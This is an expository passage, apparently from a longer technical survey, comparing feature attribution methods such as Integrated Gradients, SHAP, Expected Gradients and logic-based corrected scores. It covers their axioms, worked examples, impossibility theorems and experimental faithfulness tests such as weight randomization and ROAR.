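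Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that shares are never negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this also allows paths that double back. For example, suppose f = x₁x₂ and the path starts at (0, 0), goes once around the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and then goes through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Adding up the changes in f along each side gives −1 for x₁ and +2 for x₂. The total of 1 is correct and the method satisfies all four axioms, but x₁ gets a negative attribution even though f never falls as x₁ rises on this square.

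Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. For models with smooth gradients, the remaining methods are exactly those that average attributions over paths on which no feature ever turns back. One of these is the Shapley value with a single baseline, which averages over all n! orders of switching the features. Each order is a path along the edges of a box, whereas Integrated Gradients uses only the diagonal path.

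The symmetry step fails because the axiom only applies to features with equal values and equal baselines, so a path can follow the straight line in those cases and bend in all others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) adds the requirement that a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the attributions. Integrated Gradients is then the only method that satisfies both axioms using a single path that never turns back. The baseline Shapley value also satisfies both, and the theorem excludes it only because it averages many paths. Using a single path takes much less computation, but that doesn't show that the attributions are more accurate.

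Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove uniqueness theorems that don't assume a single path. One uses proportionality, which requires each attribution to be proportional to the input's value when the baseline is zero and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. They admit that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

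### Where it differs from the Shapley value

Suppose f = x₁x₂², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Changing either feature alone from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, and changing both raises it to 1, so each feature's Shapley value is 1/2. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, where both features equal α. The gradient for x₁ is x₂² = α², which averages 1/3, and the gradient for x₂ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which averages 2/3. Under both methods, the attributions sum to 1.

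The same pattern holds for any product of powers with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients divides the product in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. Here are the two methods on four functions, always with the baseline (0, 0):

| Function | Input | Baseline Shapley value | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
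| x₁x₂² | (1, 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/3 and 2/3 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (1, 2) | 10 and 17 | 9 and 18 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider an equal split naive when one feature has an exponent of 100 and the other an exponent of 1. For the minimum of two features, Integrated Gradients credits only x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two at every point on the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value credits both, because raising either one alone from the baseline leaves the minimum unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

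The top two rows also show a weakness of Integrated Gradients when features can only be 0 or 1. On such inputs x₂² equals x₂, so the two functions agree on every input that can occur, but their attributions differ. The difference comes entirely from how the functions behave at values like 0.5, which never occur in the data. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because it only covers functions that agree on all inputs, including fractional ones. For example, the table that defined the parity model isn't enough to determine its Integrated Gradients attributions, because they also depend on what the model returns for fractions.

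### Computing the integral and checking the sum

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the line:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) ), for k = 1 to m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′) and adding points if they differ too much.

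For x₁x₂², ten points give attributions of 0.385 and 0.770. These add up to 1.155 instead of 1, so the check reveals the error. With 100 points, the total is 1.015. With only ten intervals, taking the gradient in the middle of each one instead of at the end gives a total of 0.9975.

Checking the total is more informative here than with KernelSHAP, which forces its scores to add up, but errors can still cancel. For f = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the correct attributions are 1 and −1. A ten-point approximation of the integral gives 1.1 and −1.1, which add up to the correct total of 0 although both are 10% too large in magnitude. The check also can't detect a bad baseline or a bad path, because completeness holds for every baseline and path.

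### Black pixels and the choice of baseline

A feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. This makes sense if the baseline value means the feature is absent, but black in a photograph can also be an object's colour. Lundstrom and colleagues note that with an all-black baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird get no credit even if the network uses them to recognise the bird.

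Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a model score near zero, so that the attributions divide up nearly the whole output. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because someone can alter a photo of a microscope imperceptibly so that the network gives "elephant" a score of zero. Attributions calculated against this photo would partly describe the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions, and the researchers preferred black partly because it gives cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they replace the words with vectors of zeros, which don't correspond to any valid input.

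An obvious remedy is to average the results for a black and a white baseline. Expected Gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed in 2021, goes further and averages over baselines drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) )

A black pixel now gets zero automatically only if it is black in every baseline image. The attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, and Lundstrom and colleagues show that the other axioms carry over, some in adapted form. The method needn't compute a full integral for every baseline. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can sample a baseline and a point on the line together, and that one point per baseline is enough for an unbiased estimate.

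Expected Gradients is closely related to marginal SHAP. For f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with the four combinations of 0 and 1 as equally likely baselines, both methods attribute 1.25 to x₁ and 0.75 to x₂. With the same baselines, they agree for any polynomial in which no feature has an exponent above 1. Both still have the difficulty that someone has to choose the baseline distribution.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method involves such choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

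Two proposals from 2026 disagree about where the baseline should come from. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) propose choosing the input first and setting it to all zeros. They reason that image content consists of pixel values, for which zero is the implicit starting point. An object-detection network still returns boxes and class scores for a black image, so they treat those results as the zero point for the output. They reject starting from a neutral output and searching for an input that produces it, which they consider almost impossible with a deep network.

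The proposed zero baseline is usefully specific, but it still gives no attribution to a blackbird's black pixels, and the meaning of zero depends on how someone encoded the data.

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) attempt what Cui and Fan consider almost impossible. Their neutral point is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. The algorithm finds the shortest path from the actual prediction to this one, using the Fisher–Rao metric to measure distance between probability distributions. It then changes the image step by step so that the network's predictions roughly follow that path, and integrates the gradients along the way.

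The image often doesn't reach an even prediction. On ResNet-50, one of six image networks tested, the final prediction was still about 2.4 away from even when there was no limit on how far the image could move per step. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and 6.9 for complete certainty about one of 1,000 classes. The method normally uses a limit, which tends to make the mismatch larger. The attributions then explain the difference from wherever the image ended up, which varies from image to image. Their total missed that difference by about 42% on average for ResNet-50, compared with about 1% for the smaller ResNet-18.

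### The straight path and noisy gradients

The points between a black baseline and a photo are darkened copies of the photo, which may not be very different from the training data. If the baseline is another photo, the points are blends of the two photos. The point halfway between a vector of zeros and the vector for "good" generally doesn't correspond to any word. Gradients at points unlike the training data count as much as those near the real input, although training did little to make the network behave sensibly there. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection against the Shapley value, but it also applies to Integrated Gradients, their own method.

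The gradients of deep networks also fluctuate sharply, which makes the attributions noisy. Saturation makes this worse. The output may change mostly along a short stretch of the line between the baseline and the input, and the many points where it is flat contribute little except noise.

A small change in the input can also have a large effect on the attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLU or maximum functions, this effect may be unlimited relative to the size of the change, but that it is limited if the gradients vary smoothly. For example, for the function max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zeros, all the credit goes to x₂ at (1, 1.001) but to x₁ at (1.001, 1). At (1, 1) the attribution is undefined because the line from the baseline runs along the kink, where the gradient doesn't exist. The Shapley value stays close to an equal split at all three points.

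Researchers have tried to reduce the noise in the attributions. One method averages them over copies of the input with random noise added. Guided Integrated Gradients bends the path by first moving the features whose gradients are small. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Manifold Integrated Gradients uses a separate generative model to keep the path close to realistic inputs.

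*FRInGe* compares its own path with ten other methods, including several of these. One test reveals the pixels of a blurred image in order of their attributions and checks whether the network's confidence grows in step with the share of the total attribution revealed. Martino and Tschiatschek report that their method had the best average score on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for Integrated Gradients and 0.577 for Blur Integrated Gradients.

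When the test measured only how quickly confidence rose, Blur Integrated Gradients did better than the new method on the same network (0.563 against 0.492). Martino and Tschiatschek suspect this is partly because the test itself works by blurring. That explanation is plausible, but it also means the ranking of the methods depends on the test.

The new path's advantage depends on smoothing the image, a step specific to pictures, as well as on geometry. Versions that follow the Fisher–Rao route without smoothing scored worse on both tests. When the input changed slightly, the new method's attributions were more stable than those of Integrated Gradients on two networks and less stable on four. The method also took 5 to 22 times as long as Integrated Gradients with 300 points. On ResNet-18, for example, one image took 55 seconds instead of 3. A modest improvement on one kind of test doesn't seem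 to justify the extra time, at least for routine use.

### Paths that follow causes

Michiels and colleagues change the path to credit a feature for effects that pass through other features, which a straight-line path never does. Suppose a model takes the activity of two genes, x₁ and x₂, and returns x₂ unchanged. Gene x₁ regulates x₂, and each unit of x₁ adds two units of x₂. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), the output rises by 3, and Integrated Gradients attributes all of it to x₂. Causal Integrated Gradients attributes 2 to x₁, because x₁ causes 2 units of the rise in x₂, and the remaining 1 to x₂.

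The total is still correct, but the method violates the second part of sensitivity by design, because it credits x₁ even though the model never uses it. Like causal Shapley values, the method requires a causal diagram. It also requires a fitted model that predicts each feature from its causes.

Michiels and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features and known causal effects. For features without causes of their own, its rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true effects. Causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate but took far longer to compute, and ordinary Integrated Gradients did considerably worse. The benchmark gives higher scores for crediting features the model may not use, so this last result doesn't show that Integrated Gradients describes the model poorly. The causal methods were also given the true relationships between the features, which nobody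 has for real data.

The team then trained a network to distinguish untreated blood cells from ones that other researchers had stimulated with interferon-β, an immune signal. They based the causal diagram on a curated database of gene regulation. Causal Integrated Gradients ranked the regulators that respond to the signal higher than Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP did, but the other two were better at picking out the genes whose activity had changed most. The causal version would probably suit a biologist looking for upstream causes, but not one looking for markers of stimulated cells.

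Adding false links to the diagram hardly affected the results, but removing or reversing true links made them worse. Michiels and colleagues call their method true to the data rather than to the model, and say it isn't meant for debugging a model.

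## What attributions allow one to conclude about a model

When the loan applicant reads that her income contributed +1.2 to her score, she will probably conclude that earning more would raise it further. She is right because the lender's formula is linear, but the conclusion doesn't follow for nonlinear models, which are what people mostly use SHAP and Integrated Gradients to explain.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Liu and colleagues, who used Shapley values to study which eligibility criteria cancer drug trials could drop. They took values close to zero to mean that a criterion "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of patient survival.

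If computed exactly, a nonzero attribution from Integrated Gradients or from baseline or marginal SHAP proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, because these methods assign zero to any feature the model ignores. However, the model may use the feature only far from the input being explained, and an attribution of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature.

### The same attribution from different models

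Suppose four lenders all use the formula's terms for debt and years in the job, but each has its own curve for income. The table shows how many points each curve adds compared with the average income of 50. The curves are straight lines between the incomes shown.

| Lender | Income 50 | Income 75 | Income 80 | Income 85 | Attribution at 80 | Effect of a small raise at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
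| A (original) | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | +1.2 | raises the score |
| B | 0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | +1.2 | lowers the score |
| C | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | +1.2 | none |
| D | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | raises the score |

Each model is still a sum of separate effects, so with the average applicant as the baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both attribute to income the difference between its curve at 80 and at 50. An applicant whose income has an attribution of +1.2 can't tell from it whether a raise would help her, hurt her or make no difference. At lender D her income has an attribution of zero, yet a small raise would help her exactly as much as at lender A.

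### What Bilodeau and colleagues prove

The lenders' curves are a special case of a general theorem that covers every complete and linear attribution method. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP both qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional SHAP, but leave them to future work because the proof would need a different technique.

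The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the reference puts some weight outside the range the user is asking about. If the applicant wants to know about incomes between 75 and 85, a baseline of 50 meets the second condition. With a background distribution, a single past applicant outside the range can be enough.

The second assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any way the user might want to test near the input and are piecewise linear everywhere else. ReLU networks satisfy this at moderate sizes because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't, since their behaviour near the input determines their behaviour everywhere.

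The proof constructs models much like the four lenders':

1. Choose any behaviour of the output near the input, such as rising with income, and any number as the target attribution.
2. Build a model that depends only on this feature. It follows the chosen behaviour near the input and continues outside as a straight line with an adjustable slope.
3. By completeness, the feature's attribution is the output at the input minus the average output over the reference. The chosen behaviour already determines the first of these, but the slope changes the second. Pick the slope that makes the attribution equal the target.
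4. Repeat this with the opposite behaviour and the same target. The two models now have identical attributions, but one output rises with the feature where the other falls.

Suppose a user has a rule, possibly randomized, that takes the whole list of attributions and outputs either "a raise would help" or "a raise would hurt". Because the two models have the same attributions, the rule outputs "hurt" with the same probability p for both. It is therefore right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising model with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, the same total as for a coin flip, which uses no information about the model.

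The paper defines sensitivity and specificity as the rule's success rates on the model of each kind where it does worst. The two can add up to at most 1, so a rule that is right at least 90% of the time about every falling model must be wrong at least 90% of the time about some rising model.

The same argument applies to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would improve someone's outcome. Bilodeau and colleagues formalise an easy version, in which the user only has to say whether the output is higher on average when the feature goes up or when it goes down. The other use is finding spurious features, for instance by checking whether a model that diagnoses disease from X-rays responds to a watermark on the image. Here the user has to distinguish a model whose output doesn't change with the feature from one whose output changes by at least a set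 amount.

### How much the worst case matters

Two different models can share an attribution, since any summary loses information. The theorem further shows that these models can differ in whatever respect the user wants to test. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss earlier work by Fokkema and colleagues, which showed that continuous attribution methods can fail at recourse near a model's decision boundary. The new result applies at any input that meets the assumptions.

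The theorem's standard is that a rule must work for every model in a large class, so a rule could fail it and still do well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with an average-case result for a very simple family of polynomials and with tests on trained networks, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly performed about as well as guessing.

The average-case result is easy to reproduce with models of the form f = ax² − x. Suppose the input is 1 and the background distribution has an average of 0 and an average square of 0.75. The model's output is a − 1 and its average output is 0.75a, so the attribution is the difference, 0.25a − 1. The slope at the input is 2a − 1. The slope is positive if a is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only if a is above 4. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, the two signs therefore disagree about 31%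 of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove an error rate of at least 25% for a family of such models with different exponents.

An error rate of 31% is better than a coin flip, so in this family the sign of an attribution carries some information about the slope. But always answering "the slope is negative" would be wrong just as often, because a exceeds 0.5 about 31% of the time. I think the theorem means that an attribution doesn't guarantee anything about local behaviour. Whether an attribution is a useful hint for a particular kind of trained model is an empirical question.

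### Ways around the theorem

One can conclude more by knowing more about the model. If it is linear, as with the original loan formula, one can work out the weights from the attributions, and the weights determine how any change in the inputs affects the output. If a lender has built its model so that the score never falls as income rises, the applicant knows that a raise can't lower her score, though she learns this from the constraint and not from the attribution. Limiting how steeply the output can change isn't enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem also holds with such a limit.

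The plain gradient works for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that within a small enough neighbourhood it always distinguishes models that are sensitive to a feature from models that aren't. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at this however small the neighbourhood is, because they depend on the model's behaviour at the distant reference. At lender B the gradient for income at 80 is −0.04, which correctly shows that a small raise would hurt. But the gradient would be the same if the curve turned sharply upwards at 86, so it doesn't show what a larger raise would do.

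The most reliable option is to run the model on changed inputs. The lender can rerun its model with an income of 85 and see how the score changes. For spurious features, Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that tries random values near the input and reports a dependence if the output ever changes by more than a set amount. The test never gives a false positive, because the output doesn't change if the model doesn't respond to the feature. More tries make the test more likely to detect a real dependence.

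The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features the user tests together, so brute force won't work for a whole image. Suppose the output can change by no more than the input does, and the user wants to detect an output change of 0.01 within an input range of 0.05. By the paper's formula, five tries detect this change 92% of the time for one feature. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the paper's estimate is about 20,000 tries for a success rate above 90%.

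It also requires access to the model, which the applicant doesn't have. She might do better with attributions for two inputs, say her own application and one with an income of 85. If both use the same baseline, completeness means that the difference between the two totals equals the difference between the two scores. But computing those attributions already requires somebody to run the model on both applications, so it would be simpler to compare the scores directly.

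### A feature that fixes the prediction and scores zero

SHAP can also give a zero attribution to a feature that decided the prediction and a large one to a feature that played no part, which is the opposite of how people read attributions. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows this with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1.

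When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂. Yet at (1, 1), the SHAP score is 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only x₁ known, 1.25 with only x₂ known, and 1 with both known. Adding x₁ first raises the average output by 0.25 and adding it second lowers it by 0.25, which averages to 0. Adding x₂ first raises it by 0.5 and adding it second changes nothing, which averages to 0.25.

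The zero comes from two effects that cancel. Against the baseline (0, 0), x₁ gets a Shapley value of +0.5, and against (0, 1) it gets −0.5. The other two baselines already have x₁ = 1, so x₁ gets 0 against them, and the average over all four is 0. Using a single baseline wouldn't reliably help, because against (0, 0), x₂ gets 1, twice as much as x₁.

The score of x₂ can take any nonzero value. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) set the output to 1 − 6α at (0, 0), 1 + 2α at (0, 1) and 1 elsewhere. The SHAP scores at (1, 1) are then 0 for x₁ and α for x₂. The example above has α = 1/4. Increasing α changes the model only where x₁ = 0, but it raises the score of x₂ at an input where x₁ = 1.

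To address the objection that a four-row lookup table is too artificial to matter, the same researchers later gave an example with two inputs that range continuously from −1/2 to 3/2. The output equals x₁ if x₁ is at least 1/2. Otherwise it is x₂ + 1 if x₂ is at least 1/2, and x₂ − 2 if not. At (1, 1) the SHAP scores are 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, even though the output equals x₁ near that point. This model's output jumps at x₁ = 1/2, but *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) also describes a continuous model with the same scores.

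### Logical relevance and corrected scores

The three researchers work on logic-based explanation, which has its own definition of a relevant feature. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set must be minimal, meaning that removing any feature breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. At (1, 1) in the four-row model, the only abductive explanation is {x₁}, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

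A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can alter the prediction if they change while the rest stay fixed. Equivalently, the relevant features are exactly those that appear in some contrastive explanation. Here x₁ is again the only relevant feature, because the output stays at 1 unless x₁ changes.

Létoffé and colleagues don't blame the Shapley value for the misleading scores. They blame the value function, which averages the model's output, and propose replacing it. Their main proposal is v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. They also consider a milder version, in which v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S keep their values. For the four-row model at (1, 1), the three value functions are:

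| Known features | Average output (SHAP) | Probability that the output is 1 | Guarantee that the output is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores for x₁ and x₂ | 0 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The main proposal borrows from the study of voting power, where a voter counts as powerful if she often turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A feature likewise gets credit each time adding it turns a set of features that doesn't guarantee the prediction into one that does. Létoffé and colleagues prove that these corrected scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features. The scores also work for predictions that aren't numbers, such as "cat" or "dog", which can't be averaged.

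The milder version has no such guarantee, but it is easy to apply. A user can run the existing SHAP software on a modified model that returns 1 if the prediction is unchanged and 0 if it has changed. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees from their earlier work on misleading scores. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, and the modified version never did. They were looking for failures in that earlier work, so 43 out of 112 doesn't estimate how common the problem is in practice.

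One problem with corrected scores is that they depend on what counts as the same prediction. The 2024 paper allows a difference of up to 0.5 in its four-row example, but with that tolerance 3/2 counts as the same as 1. Fixing x₂ = 1 is then also enough to guarantee the prediction, and both features get a corrected score of 0.5. The intended scores, 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, require counting outputs as the same only when they are exactly equal, which is the test the 2026 paper uses.

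Exact equality is a poor test for a model like the lender's formula. Any change in income, debt or years in the job changes the formula's output at least slightly, so the output is guaranteed to stay the same only if all three are fixed. The corrected scores are therefore 1/3 for each feature, for every applicant and whatever the weights are. They would be more useful for the lender's final decision to approve or refuse, because many different outputs lead to the same decision.

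Corrected scores are also hard to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard for some families of classifiers that have fast algorithms for ordinary SHAP scores. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore check the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, which is fast, and average over random orders of the features. They acknowledge that the result is accurate for the sample but not necessarily for the model. Requiring exact matches in a small dataset also causes the same problem as with conditional SHAP scores. If no two people in the dataset have the same income, each person's income alone "guarantees" whatever the model predicts for them.

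The researchers used samples from the SHAP software to compare the top five features under the two kinds of score on 11 datasets. Average agreement, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which fits the image network but seems too strong for the decision trees. The comparison also can't show which ranking is better, because the two kinds of score may measure different things.

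### Departing from the average and guaranteeing the output

A defender of SHAP can reply that its scores are meant to divide the gap between the prediction and the average output, not to show which features guarantee the prediction. In the four-row model this gap is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the scores of 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂ are a reasonable account of it. Knowing x₁ fixes the output at 1. This is higher than the output one would expect without knowing either feature, but lower than the output one would expect knowing only that x₂ is 1. The two effects cancel, so x₁ gets a score of 0.

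If a contract pays a worker exactly the average wage, it completely determines her pay but explains none of the difference between her pay and the average, because there is no difference. The contract is relevant to why she earns what she does, but not to why she earns more or less than others.

Although Bilodeau and colleagues criticize SHAP, they support part of this reply. They trace SHAP's failures partly to completeness, which is generally poorly suited to questions about what would happen if a feature changed.

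I find the reply convincing as a defence of the calculation. The four-row model doesn't reveal an error in SHAP, just as an average of zero isn't an error when half the numbers are +1 and half are −1. But accepting the reply means giving up the interpretation that many users rely on. Liu and colleagues' inference about eligibility criteria depends on a score near zero meaning "no effect", which it doesn't under the defender's interpretation.

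Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the most significant findings in the many publications built on the SHAP software should be reassessed. This is reasonable for findings that depend on treating a small score as proof that a feature doesn't matter, or a large one as proof that it determines the outcome. The counterexample is less of a problem for a paper that only reports how predictions differ from their average.

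### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A further inference goes from one model to the data behind it. If income ranks above debt in one credit model, a lender might conclude that income is the stronger predictor of repayment in general. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking can support this kind of conclusion when features are correlated. Their theorem is about global importance, such as the average absolute SHAP score over many inputs, and considers three properties:

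- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the right total.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. No ranking can then be complete, stable and faithful to the model. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model, so the ranking is wrong for the model in which the lower-ranked feature is more important.

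If x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ make the same predictions on all real data, so the data give no reason to prefer either one. Yet marginal SHAP gives all the importance to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging the importances and accepting ties. Averaging over the two models here gives each feature an importance of 0.25. This is a sensible way to study the data, but an applicant rejected by one model needs an explanation of that model rather than of an average.

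The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from its assumption that two models disagree about the order of features, since no single order can then match both. It is more useful to know how often training produces such disagreements, and correlation alone doesn't guarantee them. Suppose the target is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.5 with x₁. With enough data, any sensible training procedure will give x₁ the higher importance every time. Caraker and colleagues state that disagreement is inevitable for any correlation above zero, but their argument holds only if the two features are also interchangeable in the data. They report unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they tested.

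The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers, and its broader claims deserve some caution. The researchers checked their proofs with Lean, software that verifies each step of a deduction. This rules out most logical errors, but it can't establish that the assumptions hold for real models. The paper also says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but their theorem is about methods that have both, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

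## Experimental tests of whether attributions reflect the model

The impossibility theorems don't settle how well attributions describe the models people actually train. This is hard to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered to a model wouldn't need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They can scramble the model and see whether the attributions change, remove the top-ranked features and see whether the model gets worse, or build a test case in which they choose the right answer themselves.

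### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the minimal requirement that the explanation of a trained network should change if what the network learned is erased. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and compared the attributions for the same image before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels.

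Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that highlights coarse regions of an image, changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. Its sharp, convincing pictures resemble those Adebayo and colleagues got from an edge detector, which has no access to the model.

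For Integrated Gradients, the result depends on whether the attributions keep their signs. With signs, the rank correlation between the attributions before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the rankings stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

The size of an Integrated Gradients attribution depends partly on the input itself, because the formula multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. For example, a linear model might have a baseline of zeros and weights drawn at random from a zero-mean normal distribution. If two pixels have values of 200 and 2, each attribution is equally likely to be positive or negative, but the brighter pixel gets the larger absolute attribution more than 99% of the time. Summed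 magnitude and attribution entropy both use absolute values, so they discard the signs, which responded most clearly when the weights were randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SHAP. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that Deep SHAP's attributions change when the model's weights are randomised.

A method can fail the test because of the task rather than a flaw in the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that the images in the original experiments mostly show a single object. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, which would make their attributions look alike. They designed tasks where they knew which part of the image mattered. In one, each image joined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined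 the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photos for a random one, so it passed. The evidence is mostly example pictures, but it is enough to show that the choice of task affects the result.

Passing a randomization test doesn't prove that a method's attributions reflect the model. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that pure noise gets a nearly perfect score when the test uses a common measure of image similarity, because the test rewards attributions that change and two unrelated patterns of noise don't resemble each other. This favours methods with noisy attributions, including Integrated Gradients to some extent.

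They also argue that a faithful method should keep some of its attributions when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the network can't respond to it either, so the lake should get little attribution before and after randomisation. After they randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, an image network with connections that skip layers, its output scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. When they instead covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation predicted the effects considerably better than Integrated Gradients did, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

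Sarpong and Commey call randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" seems too strong if the randomised network still behaves much like the original. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites these shortcomings but still runs the test as one of several diagnostics, which is probably the right use for it.

### Removing the top-ranked features

A more direct test is to delete the features with the largest attributions and measure how far the model's accuracy or confidence falls. The insertion test does the reverse, adding features back to a blank or blurred input. But a photo full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may fail on it regardless of which pixels are missing.

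Hooker and colleagues measured how serious this is using a ResNet-50 network that correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary photos from ImageNet, a large image dataset. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still in the images, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because they looked different from the images it was trained on.

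Their benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks from scratch after replacing the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, then measures their accuracy. A bigger drop in accuracy counts in favour of the attribution method. On synthetic data with 4 useful features out of 16, the researchers tried the worst possible ranking, with the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed flat until all 12 useless features (75% of the total) had been removed.

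"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 attribution methods and variants on three image datasets by removing the pixels each method ranked highest and training new networks on the altered images, five for each share of pixels removed. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients, plain gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest hurt accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Removing those ranked highest by VarGrad or SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine attributions from 15 noisy copies of an image, hurt accuracy far more.

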